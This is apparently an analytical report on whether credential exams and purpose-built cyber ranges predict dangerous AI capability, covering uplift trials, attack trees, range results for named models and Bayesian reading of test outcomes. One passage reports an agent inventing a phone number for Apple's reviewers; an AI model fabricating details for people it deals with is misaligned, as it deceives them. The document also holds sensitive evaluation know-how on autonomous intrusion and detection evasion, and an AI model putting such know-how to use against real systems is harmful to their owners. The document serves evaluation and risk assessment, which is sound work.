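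There seems to be no published randomised trial of novices doing lab work with 2026 models. Active Site plans to repeat its study. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more worrying results from its own research. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments.

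These findings make a large effect more plausible than the Active Site trial alone would. But writing a feasible plan is closer to the tasks in the computer-based study than to carrying out the plan. And a novice's success with a model is evidence of uplift only if similar novices do worse without it. It is easy to underestimate how well novices do without a model. In the Active Site trial, more people than expected managed cell culture with only the internet.

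### Who gains most from AI

An exam gives a model one score, but how much the model helps depends on the user. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants in a live 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges. They provided an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 chat messages.

People with more hacking knowledge tended to write better, more technically detailed prompts. Many with less knowledge asked the same thing repeatedly in the hope of a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". Skill with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Participants with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while some with moderate hacking expertise and little AI experience solved few challenges. These groups were small, and participants rated their own expertise.

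Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The strongest agent cost $96.32 to run, would have placed second overall, and beat most of the human teams that could use an assistant. The main limit on those teams was often how well they explained the problem to the model, rather than how well the model could reason. An attacker who lets an agent work alone avoids this limit, much as RAND's retest did.

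Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. The only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team finished 32. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the 3.2 ratio could partly reflect differences between the teams that did and those that didn't. In a 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, but Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused their high rankings.

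The RAND trial and the contest run by Tang and colleagues may seem to conflict, because novices gained most in one and experts used AI best in the other. But using AI well is different from gaining a lot from it. Uplift for a person with skill $s$ is

$$U(s) = W(s) - B(s)$$

In a hypothetical example, AI raises a novice's chance of success on an easy task from 20% to 40% and an expert's from 80% to 85%, so the novice gains more. On a hard task, the novice fails with or without AI, while the expert's chance rises from 20% to 45%. A trial that tests only one group at one level of difficulty can therefore miss the people a model helps most.

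The Active Site trial found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI in cell culture, which isn't surprising because the researchers recruited only people with very little experience. Individuals still differed a great deal. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have completed the core tasks. Four did in one group and five in the other, which suggests that the same few people tended to succeed at everything. A biosecurity assessor may care more about these people than about the average novice, but measuring how AI affects them would take a much larger trial.

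Trained biologists could be a greater concern, since they can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills. In lessons published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of the Active Site trial's senior researchers calls for studies of how much AI helps teams of experts. The researcher warns that these studies are harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is harder to define than success with an established procedure.

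### What a correlation would require

To learn whether exam scores predict uplift, researchers would need both measurements for several models. Each model would take the same exam under the same conditions. Comparable groups of people would then attempt realistic tasks with each model, while a control group attempted them without AI. If $X_m$ is the exam score of model $m$, the quantity of interest is

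$$r = \text{corr}(X_m,\; W_m - B)$$

In a correlation between exam scores and uplift, each model is one data point, even if its trial has a thousand participants. Five models would not be enough for much confidence, because a correlation of 0.8 among them has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With ten models, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.95. Random error in the uplift estimates would also tend to pull the observed correlation towards zero.

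Nobody seems to have published a correlation between scores and what people can do with a model, either for a practical exam or for any bespoke evaluation of dangerous capability. The Active Site trial offers roughly one data point. Its participants could use o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet AI had no detectable effect on the main outcome. A high score therefore need not mean a large effect in the lab, but scores could still be informative, because models with lower scores might have helped even less.

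A high correlation could also mislead. Newer models usually score higher on almost every test, so an exam could correlate with uplift only because both rise over time. The exam would be useful to a risk assessor if it predicted uplift better than a general benchmark, or if it could distinguish between models of similar general ability. It should also predict the results for models the researchers had not used to fit the relationship.

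The cost depends heavily on the task. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. Estimating each model's uplift separately is more demanding because each model needs its own group of people.

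With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need a little over 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Testing ten models would require more than 3,000 participants. Researchers could reduce that number by measuring progress through each step or using tasks that about half the control group can do, but they would then have to show that these measures predict success at the whole workflow.

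METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. That would build up the data needed to correlate benchmark scores with trial results, provided the trials stayed similar enough to compare. In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This made the conditions more realistic, but no one could attribute the result to a particular model, which is necessary for such a correlation.

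Hacking is an easier place to start because the tasks take hours and need no laboratory. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard uplift benchmarks for cyberattacks, along with a database that links misuse of AI to actual malicious activity. RAND's existing challenges already have results from people with and without AI, so other researchers could give novices several agents of different strengths and compare the gains with the agents' exam scores. They would have to include some older or weaker models, or write harder challenges, because if every agent solves everything, uplift won't vary between them and the study can't test whether exam scores predict it.

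## How specially built evaluations compare with exams

Nobody has shown that any test score predicts what people achieve with a model, so a risk assessor has to judge a test largely by how its designers built it. To decide what to test, exam providers start from a job, whereas designers of specially built evaluations work backwards from a harm.

### From a threat to a test

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes one way to do this. Irregular, the testing company that worked with AISI on token budgets, starts with a real intrusion. Its staff work out what decisions and constraints the attackers faced. They draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps and shows the alternative routes to it. They label each step with the skills it requires and anything that must already be in place, such as an administrator's password. They then build a new network on which a model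 can attempt the attack.

An attack tree helps designers find the steps that stop attackers. Suppose one route to a customer database has three steps: getting in, reaching the database server, and copying the data out before anyone notices. If an attacker succeeds at these steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the chance of completing the route is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.072$$

or about 7%. A model that made getting in certain would raise this only to 8%, while one that raised the last probability from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise it to 36%. Someone measuring danger should therefore write most of the tasks for the last step, which the penetration-testing exams barely test.

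CyScenarioBench includes single tasks, sequences that follow one branch of a tree, and whole campaigns with several possible routes. Irregular added the longer formats because models often do well on separate tasks but fail to chain them together or recover from their own errors. The simulated companies have monitoring tools that react to an intruder, and in some scenarios the model has to find a password in a recorded meeting. The companies' simulated employees differ in how easily they can be tricked, whereas their nearest equivalent in the exams, the BSCP's simulated user, clicks every link.

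Designers also need a human baseline to relate a score to some kind of attacker. AISI grades its shorter hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in security, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. AISI also records how long an expert would need for each task. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

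Finally, the designers have to keep the tasks private. Irregular doesn't release its scenarios, so models can't train on published solutions, but outsiders also can't check whether the scenarios are as realistic as Irregular says.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The designers of AISI's first two cyber ranges planted weaknesses in them. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. A run that used the full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

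Counting steps gives more information than counting complete solves. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, so it could already do a good part of the attack.

Published scores for The Last Ones vary. Mythos Preview's scores of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 are for different versions of the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gentic.news reported 2 solves in 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10. AISI's figure is preferable because AISI ran the tests, though a difference of one solve hardly changes the estimate of the model's ability.

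A more serious difficulty is knowing why a model stopped. AISI points out that a stalled run could mean that the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or that it couldn't keep a long plan going. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, but AISI reported that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure was therefore no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment in factories or power stations. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

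Neither range had defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. Its shorter tasks were already close to saturation. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that low limit, along with a simple scaffold, because with more tokens the models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. This lets AISI compare models from different years, but it means AISI deliberately understates what the newest can do.

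### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the designers did not deliberately build an attack path into it.

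Exam candidates know that a way in exists. Models tested on a network with no planted route don't have that assurance, and their failures are harder to interpret. If every model had failed, it would have been unclear whether the models were weak or the network had no exploitable flaw. Once one model gets in, the network is known to be exploitable, so the other models' failures are stronger evidence of weakness.

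AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a computing infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The run that made headlines, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest.

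Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months of building. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with making it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. An OSCP+ candidate can pass by recognising known weaknesses and adapting published exploits, so a pass on that exam would not have revealed this behaviour.

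Three conditions limit what the solves show. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to public use. The network had automated security controls, but no staff watching for an intruder. A set-up error also meant that the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

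The set-up error only slightly weakens the claim that the models can work their way through a well-built network once inside, but it means the result can't be used as evidence that they can break in from the internet. Models also start inside the network on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so AISI has not yet shown on any of these three ranges that a model can get in from outside. The exams are better on this point because the OSCP+'s stand-alone machines and the BSCP's web applications both test entry. AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with separate runs from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

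The samples are also smaller than they look. A perfect record in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate well below 100%. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which 12 successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{12} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.74$$

A success rate of 74% would still be alarming, so this matters less than the fact that only one network was tested. The 23 solves are good evidence that the Astra models can reliably get through Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about other hardened networks, because every run may have depended on the same mistake by the designers. AISI says only that the models found routes its staff had not put there. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an intruder has fewer ways in but less to search.

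AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair because two models passed the test every time. But this also means that, from its first day of use, the institute's hardest range could not separate the best models by success rate, only by time and cost.

### Where exam-like tasks run out of room

Irregular has tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three suites that range from short, prepared exercises to real products, so it is possible to see on which kinds of task the two models differ. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 well-defined tasks, and the ones that involve attacking a simulated network are probably most like a practical exam. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including phones, databases and browsers.

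Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains how to test models on real products. For each challenge, the designers set the system, the model's starting position and the goal, such as reading a phone's contacts after the user opens a web page. They don't plant a flaw or suggest a route. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it can obtain only by reaching the goal. The designers also leave markers that reveal partial progress, such as an app with a unique name installed on the phone. A model working through the browser has no legitimate way to learn that name, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a real vulnerability.

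The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: attacks on a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
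| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the network tasks would conclude that Astra was slightly better than Sol. On the easy real systems, it succeeded more than four times as often. Both results could come from the same improvement. In a common model of test performance, the chance $P$ that a candidate of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta - b = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

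On the easy real systems, $\theta - b$ rose from about −1.82 for Sol to 0.53 for Astra, an increase in ability of 2.35 units. On tasks where Sol already scored 94%, the same increase gives an expected score of 99.4%. A gain of 49 points on the real systems and about 5 on those tasks could therefore reflect an equal gain in ability, because scores on those tasks had almost no room to rise.

Attacking an unfamiliar product is partly a different skill from attacking a small prepared network, and Astra may have improved more at attacking unfamiliar products. The network tasks can't show whether it did, because no model could have beaten Sol by more than six points on them. A practical exam that strong models pass has the same problem, so two models that both pass OSCP+ could differ as much on real systems as Sol and Astra do.

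The two models scored almost the same on avoiding detection, where both had plenty of room to improve. This suggests that progress had been slow on evasion, one of the skills the exams leave out, although a suite of 22 tasks can include only a few on each skill.

Irregular's difficulty labels are less reliable than its totals. Scores should fall as challenges get harder, but Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Because the challenges have no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard each one is. Irregular bases its published difficulty bands on predictions from features such as the programming language and how closely other people have already examined the code. The zeros in the Elite band are also ambiguous, because some of those challenges may have no feasible solution. The overall result is safer to quote, with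 Astra solving 86 challenges and Sol 34.

Real systems also change. A flaw that nobody knew about in June may be public by September, which makes the challenge built on that system easier. Irregular therefore compares models only when it tests them at the same time on the same version of the suite. A developer can't set a permanent danger threshold at, say, 50% on FrontierCyber, whereas an exam's pass mark keeps roughly the same meaning from year to year.

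### Three hundred servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) took a more public approach in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, building 300 servers and testing 19 models on them. Each server ran one program with a known, serious flaw and either one or three programs without known flaws, so the agent had to work out which to attack. The agent received the server's network address and common tools, including Metasploit, but no hints. It succeeded if it gained a command line on the server. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and models with stronger general capabilities tended to do better.

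The spread shows that the test still separated these models. However, the 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, each placed on ten servers with different neighbours. If a model that can exploit a flaw on one server can exploit it on all ten, the test has 30 independent tasks. For the top model, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.693 \times 0.307}{n}}$$

or 2.7 percentage points with $n = 300$ and 8.4 points with $n = 30$. The right figure is probably somewhere between the two, because the neighbouring programs do create some extra variation.

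The test is similar in content to the first half of a stand-alone OSCP+ machine. The agent has to find the weak program, choose an exploit and get in, but it doesn't have to take over an administrator's account or move to another machine. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real networks often have decoys and active defences. So a test that researchers build for AI isn't necessarily closer to severe harm than an exam. This test's main advantages are its size and that others can repeat it, because Luo and colleagues released the servers and the scaffold. But it will become less useful over time, since future models can train on the published material.

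These models could probably score higher. The strongest models failed mainly because they had limited tools and used them badly, and the scaffold was deliberately general. An attacker could improve the tools and the scaffold.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers think that even realistic test environments leave out too much. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent one long, messy task in the real world and studying closely what it does. They argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can train models on any task precise enough to grade automatically. Benchmarks can also understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a form that requires proof that the user is human.

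They look at five features to decide how open-world an evaluation is:

- whether it involves live services or users
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks
- whether there are few enough tasks to study each one closely
- whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability in question
- whether the assessment relies on reading the agent's logs, not on a single score

In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The testers found in the logs that it had also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Writing the app cost only $25, so the total alone would be a very poor estimate of what a spammer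 would have to pay.

This format works well for showing that a model can do something dangerous at all, because one documented success is enough. It works poorly for showing that one model is more dangerous than another, because luck can easily outweigh the difference between them when each has only a few runs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and they also warn that human help can make it unclear what the agent achieved. They let a person clear only obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, which is stricter than azisaz's practice.

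The main obstacle to open-world evaluations of dangerous capabilities is getting permission. The ARTEMIS study came close to an open-world evaluation of hacking because it used a live university network with the university's consent. Few owners of power stations would agree to a similar test, and nobody could responsibly let a novice try to make a real pathogen with a model's help. Evaluators will have to use simulations and harmless substitutes to test for the most severe harms, which matter most for capability thresholds.

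### Exams and bespoke evaluations side by side

| | Practical exams | Bespoke evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Providers choose tasks to match a job, mostly from the technical middle of an attack. | Designers can target any step that stops attackers, but AISI's ranges have so far started inside the network. |
| Realism | Candidates attack planted flaws without opposition, and know that a way in exists. | This varies from planted routes to real phones and databases. Active defenders are rare. |
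| Secrecy | Providers protect live exams, but AI testers use practice material with public solutions. | Irregular keeps its scenarios private. Luo and colleagues published their servers. |
| Human baseline | Many people take the exams, but researchers seldom see detailed results. | Baselines are often thin, and many of AISI's are estimates. |
| Cost | Testers pay little, because the provider has already built the exam. | Building is expensive: Zero Energy took five months. Running it is cheap, at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve. |
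| Reproducibility | Anyone can repeat a practice exam, if the provider's rules allow it. | Outsiders can't rerun private tests, and scores on real systems go out of date. |
| Independence | The provider has usually set the tasks and pass mark with no AI developer in mind. | Testers usually depend on developers for access, and some work with them directly. |
| Saturation | The best models probably pass or soon will, and providers have no reason to raise the standard for people. | Tests can saturate on first use, but designers can build harder ones. |

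The clearest advantages of specially built evaluations are that they cover threats better and can be replaced with harder ones when models saturate them. When The Last Ones became too easy, AISI built Zero Energy. OffSec can't make its exams harder in the same way, because nearly every human candidate would fail an exam that could separate GPT-6 Astra from its successor.

Exams make it easier to compare a model with people. Employers and security professionals know roughly what an OSCP holder can do, even if holders vary, but no comparable group of people has attempted AISI's ranges. Outsiders can also inspect exams, at least to some extent. Anyone who doubts azisaz's result can try PortSwigger's practice exams, whereas readers have to take Irregular's word that CyScenarioBench is realistic.

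### Who can check a bespoke result

Luo and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Anthropic report results from cyber ranges without fully disclosing the scaffolds, the targets or the rules. Developers have a good reason to withhold some of these details, since publishing a target can ruin the test and might help attackers. But they could still publish the test conditions and let an outside expert inspect the targets in confidence.

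AISI found and reported the set-up error in Zero Energy, so readers could see which conclusions still held. If a developer made the same mistake in a private test and missed it, outsiders would have no way to find it. Exams can have faults too, but thousands of candidates take them and have good reason to complain.

Developers are also involved in many of these tests. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of Astra. AISI is a government body, but it needed OpenAI to provide GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with the safeguards off. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November. AISI published its results on 1 December, when the model was already public. SpecterOps (2026), which helped build Zero Energy, announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network to offer customers OpenAI's hacking tools.

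None of this is evidence that anyone altered a result. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests itself, and the results supported OpenAI's decision to give its models the highest danger rating in its safety policy. This doesn't prove independence, though. A company that sells security tools may benefit when people think its models are exceptionally good at hacking, so the usual assumption that developers want low scores doesn't always hold.

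Even with specially built evaluations, evaluators can disagree about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can either produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

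Both conclusions could be right, because AISI and Irregular seem to mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was a carefully designed network with nobody defending it, while Irregular's most difficult challenges involve new chains of attacks on heavily protected products. Until the threshold defines the word, evaluators can disagree about whether a given target counts as hardened. An exam pass avoids this dispute only because nobody has tied it to a threshold.

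### The missing link to harm

In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying evaluators were testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". With extra training and human expertise, his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thought the field was a long way from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells its own AI attack testing, so Slater has an interest in finding the public tests inadequate. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber have since addressed part of his complaint, but not the part about real environments with people defending them.

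Irregular says CyScenarioBench can show whether a model would enable people with little experience to carry out attacks, and proposes to measure how much less expertise they would need. But the benchmark's scores come from models working through scenarios, with no control group of novices, so they measure only what a model can do on its own. Trials with people are needed to test whether that ability turns into uplift.

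The new flaws that GPT-6 Astra found during FrontierCyber are probably the strongest link between any of these tests and the real world. One was in a widely used database program, including its latest release, and let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Criminals would want such a flaw because companies run the same software that was tested. Astra also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox.

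Even in real software, finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack. To learn whether scores on specially built evaluations predict harm, researchers would have to compare the scores with the results people get when they use the models against defended systems. AISI says it plans to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges, and to track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems. If the same models also took certification exams, researchers could compare their exam scores with the penetration test results.

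## What a pass or a fail should change in a risk assessment

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before those comparisons are done, using the evidence they have. An exam result matters only if it could change what they do.

### From test results to decisions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new model first takes a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It either decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. No score is binding, because the committee also considers how sound each test was. Company leaders make the final decision.

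On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its highest danger rating, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra. It reached this view after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. By then, experts had also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, and it had found previously unknown flaws in both. One of its attacks escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had already taken precautions because it was in doubt, but it wanted evidence from well-protected real software before it gave the rating.

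Anthropic relies less on scores set in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), says that the company cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This flexibility helps when tests saturate within months. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that in standard risk management, an organisation judges a risk against criteria it set beforehand. Without such criteria, a developer that gets an alarming result can decide afterwards that the test didn't matter.

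### What the thresholds describe

A model reaches High, one of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, which requires a model to produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, with almost no human direction. OpenAI may change this wording, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

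None of the penetration-testing exams matches either threshold. The CPTS comes closest to High because candidates attack a company-style network from outside and work their way in. But the exam uses one network with planted flaws and no defenders, while "scaling" implies that the model can attack many targets cheaply. BSCP candidates must discover vulnerabilities, but only in practice applications, where a flaw is no use to a criminal.

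OpenAI has also explained, in plainer terms, that High means models that can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The exams award no points for stealth, so a model could pass all three and still fall short of High. A pass falls even further short of Critical, since an OSCP+ candidate can pass with published exploits.

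The mismatch is greater in biology. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Measuring that help, or uplift, requires a control group, whereas a laboratory credential certifies what one candidate can do. A trial like Active Site's matches Anthropic's wording much more closely than any exam does.

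OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that speed up AI research. None of these corresponds to an engineering licence, so a model would not reach any of them by passing the structural PE exam.

### Do safety frameworks use credential exams?

Credential exams seem to play little or no part in developers' safety frameworks. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's thresholds mention them. The best overview for cybersecurity is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper describes five kinds of test: capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), cyber ranges, benchmarks, attempts by security experts to draw out dangerous abilities, and controlled trials with people. Its closest example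 to a practical exam is a CTF in which agents break into Hack The Box machines.

The Forum also lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and similar documents. The list includes Cybench and a programming test but no credential exam. It isn't complete, so a system card may still cite such an exam. OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam result, but as evidence of general ability.

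Laws may follow the same pattern. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. If regulators keep building on company frameworks, exams will probably have no formal role unless developers adopt them first. A developer could still submit an exam result as part of its evidence.

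Even if a framework included an exam, the result alone would be unlikely to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several evaluations with other evidence, and adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### What a pass proves and a fail leaves open

A pass without leaked answers or decisive human help shows that the model has at least the tested ability in those conditions. A fail is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have elicited it badly, for instance with a poor scaffold or a version that refused the task. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use.

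This is a problem for developers, who often want to show that a model lacks a capability. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe because it can't cause the harm. They warn that an attacker may put in much more effort than the developer did. To compensate, their colleagues give testers extra advantages when testing safeguards.

Examiners could allow the banned tools, multiply the time limit and have an expert give hints. A model that still failed would be much less likely to succeed when used by a criminal, so its failure would be useful evidence.

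Whatever a pass proves about ability, how strongly it indicates danger depends on how often harmless models also pass. Kaur (2026) makes this point about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the same reasoning applies to exams. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its result doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is stronger evidence of safety than five failed attempts with a method that succeeds against 90% and 85%.

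### Working through the numbers

Suppose a risk assessor wants to know whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold. Before the exam, other benchmarks and the previous model's record suggest a 20% probability. If $D$ means that the model is dangerous in this sense and $\neg D$ that it isn't, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

$$P(D \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\text{pass} \mid D)\,P(D) + P(\text{pass} \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)}$$

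All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often dangerous and harmless models pass a practical exam. Take a hard exam that 60% of dangerous models pass and 20% of the others. After a pass, the probability of danger is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 43\%$$

After a fail, the probability that the model is dangerous is $0.08/0.72$, or about 11%. A pass more than doubles the prior probability, but the model is still more likely than not to be below the threshold. A fail doesn't rule out danger, because four in ten dangerous models fail this exam.

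Now suppose models improve until 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the others pass. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only $0.19/0.67$, or about 28%, while a fail lowers it to $0.01/0.33$, or about 3%. The exam is now useful for ruling out danger but provides little evidence of it. A pass still demonstrates the same skill, but many harmless models now have that skill too.

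A fault in the test weakens the evidence from either a pass or a fail and leaves the other unchanged. In the table, leaked answers weaken the evidence from a pass on the hard exam because they cause 30% of attempts to pass, whatever the model's ability. In the last row, a bad scaffold weakens the evidence from a fail on the easy exam because it causes 30% of attempts to fail.

| Exam | Probability of danger after a pass | After a fail |
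|---|---|---|
| Hard exam | 43% | 11% |
| Hard exam with leaked answers | 29% | 11% |
| Easy exam | 28% | 3% |
| Easy exam with a bad scaffold | 28% | 13% |

Poor elicitation is therefore most damaging when an assessor uses a fail as reassurance, and contamination when someone cites a pass as a warning.

Fails on the easy exam are informative, but they also become rarer as models improve. If 99.5% of dangerous models and 95% of the others pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 21%. A fail would still lower it to about 2%, but only one model in 25 would fail. Penetration-testing exams are probably approaching this point for the leading models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical. Both would probably pass the OSCP+, in which case the exam can't distinguish between those two levels.

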